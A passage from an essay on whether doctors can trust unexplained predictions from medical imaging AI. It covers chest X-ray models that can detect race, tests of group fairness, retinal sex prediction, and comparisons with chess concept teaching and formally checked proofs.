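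Some philosophers would refuse on principle to rely on these predictions. *The Fate of Explanatory Reasoning in the Age of Big Data* draws on Cicero's book about divination to argue, roughly, that people need some knowledge of causes or laws before they use a correlation to predict. The argument appeals to correlations that arise by chance. But testing on fresh data exposes most of those, and a coincidence in one hospital's X-rays would not have kept giving accurate predictions in another's.

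The paper also discusses a version, by the philosophers William Roche and Elliott Sober, of the argument that an explanation adds nothing to a known record. It replies that many inferences do not start from known frequencies, but concedes that explanation may play no direct part in those that do. That concession applies to inferences from a test record, which is a set of known frequencies.

A better reason for refusing is that nobody can foresee when an unknown pattern will stop working. A doctor who knows that a model relies on a postal district with a toxic factory can ask whether the factory is still open. If a model relies on something unknown in the retina, she cannot tell whether a new camera will affect its predictions. The hospital would have to retest the model after every change that might affect them.

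### Accepting it after testing

Someone who believes in testing can agree to that, and most of the models described here did well when researchers tried them on new data. But the X-ray result worries even people who don't object to unexplained predictions. Hospitals want a program that finds disease, and while learning to do that, it might also learn to recognize race and treat patients differently because of it.

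*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the 2022 paper, warns that if a model used race to misclassify every Black patient, a radiologist looking at the same X-rays could not tell. A doctor can normally catch some of a model's mistakes by looking at the same image, but here she cannot see what in the image indicates race.

Earlier research had found that X-ray models wrongly declared Black patients and women healthy more often than White patients and men. Gichoya and colleagues combined this with their own finding that models can learn to recognize race from X-rays, and wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes. They had not shown this, because a model trained to find pneumonia need not use race even if it could learn to recognize it.

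Sutariya and Petersen tested how much information about race a diagnostic model contains. They trained a network to recognize diseases, froze it, and tried to predict race from the numbers inside it. The AUC was 0.64, and 0.62 on another hospital's patients. This is better than guessing but far below the 0.97 of a model trained to recognize race. They also cite a finding by Ben Glocker and colleagues that diagnostic models contained about as much information on race as a network trained on everyday photographs, from which it was unlikely to learn anything about race in X-rays.

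Sutariya and Petersen then tried to remove the information by changing the pictures. These are the results on the other hospital's patients, where the gap is the average difference between races in the AUC for diagnosis:

| Picture | AUC for race | AUC for diagnosis | Gap between races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
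| Everything outside the lung area blacked out | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Cropping the images narrowed the gap a little and barely worsened diagnosis. Blacking out the surroundings hid race best, but it made diagnosis worse and left the gap as large as before. A hospital that checked only whether its model could still recognize race would have wrongly chosen the blacked-out images.

Other evidence is less reassuring. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines models that analyse X-rays and images of skin and eyes. According to MIT News (2024), the models that were best at predicting race, sex and age also had the largest differences in accuracy between groups. That fits the theory that they use race as a shortcut, though something else could cause both. An earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging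 AI In The Wild* (2023), reports that removing the shortcuts could shrink the differences on data similar to the training data. But the fairer models tended to be less precise, and their stated probabilities were less reliable.

As a remedy, Gichoya and colleagues recommend testing a model separately for each group, but the choice of test matters. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 chest X-ray models on patients from one of the collections used in 2022. None of the models had a significant racial difference in AUC, but 107 had one in the false-positive rate, the share of patients without a condition whom the model classifies as having it.

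Both results can be true because the AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Suppose a model scores everyone in one group ten points higher than similar patients in another. It still ranks sick patients above healthy ones equally well within each group. But if the hospital treats any score above 50 as a sign of disease, healthy people in the first group will be more likely to get a false alarm.

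A hospital can find such a difference, and often reduce it, without knowing which patterns the model uses. For example, it could adjust the model's scores. Lotter reduced a model's tendency to miss disease in some groups by correcting for how the images were taken, without using the patients' race.

So most of the worry about race calls for better tests, which need records of patients' race. Auditors can compare patients by race, sex and age because hospitals record them, but a model might recognize some other trait that no hospital records. Before 2022, few radiologists would have thought to ask whether an X-ray model treated patients differently by race, since they believed X-rays did not show it.

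### Teaching people to see it

Researchers can try to turn an unexplained pattern into something people can learn, instead of just accepting or refusing the prediction. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes an attempt to do this for retinal images, using features that eye doctors already know how to measure. Women's retinas had a more oval optic disc and more green and blue, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea. A simple statistical model using such features predicted sex in young adults with an AUC of 0.78.

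Anyone can check these features with a ruler and a colour chart. The two studies looked at different people, but the gap between 0.78 and 0.97 is large enough to suggest that the neural network uses much that the list leaves out. A doctor who knew the list would understand some of the evidence for the prediction but could not reproduce the prediction.

The eye researchers' 2026 paper compares their problem with chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, where programs find excellent moves and experts have to work out afterwards why they are good. In chess, Lisa Schut and colleagues have tried to speed this up. They searched for concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, and chose positions that illustrated each one. After a few grandmasters had studied these positions along with the program's moves, they were better at finding its moves in other positions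 of the same kind.

This is encouraging because it shows that people can learn at least some of what a machine has discovered. But there were very few pupils, and they were among the best players in the world. Chess also suits this kind of teaching, because a player who doubts a move can try the alternatives on the board, while a doctor who doubts a prediction about a patient's heart may have to wait five years to find out whether it was right.

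People can also learn to see a pattern without knowing why it works. If doctors learned to tell men's retinas from women's at a glance, they would be like dermatologists who recognize a malignant mole but struggle to describe it. The skill would still be very useful, because a doctor who can see the pattern can notice when a scratch on the lens has produced something that looks like it, or when a patient's eye is unusual. Nobody can do that for the race models, because nobody has learned to see the patterns those models use.

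### When a program can check the reasoning

In mathematics, people can sometimes accept a machine's conclusion with complete confidence even when nobody understands why it is true. A language model can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program checks the steps. If it finds no error, the theorem follows from the axioms, even if the proof is thousands of lines long and no mathematician can identify its main idea.

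Mathematicians may still want a better proof, because understanding one theorem helps them find others. Somebody also has to check that the formal statement says what the mathematician meant, but they can do that without following the proof. If the model writes its proof in ordinary English, nothing guarantees that it is correct, so experts have to read the argument and look for gaps themselves.

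A program can check part of a medical prediction in the same way. By repeating the arithmetic, it can confirm that a model's score follows from the pixels and the model's parameters. But nobody doubted the arithmetic. The doctor wants to know whether patients with such images really have the disease, which cannot be deduced from the pixels and can only be established by examining patients.

A test on patients also covers less than a proof does. A proof about all prime numbers holds even for primes nobody has written down. A test on 12,000 patients shows how often a model was right about them, and supports a conclusion about the next patient only if she resembles them in the ways that matter. If nobody recognises the pattern the model uses, the hospital cannot list those ways. Unlike a theorem, the test result may also no longer apply after the hospital buys a new scanner.
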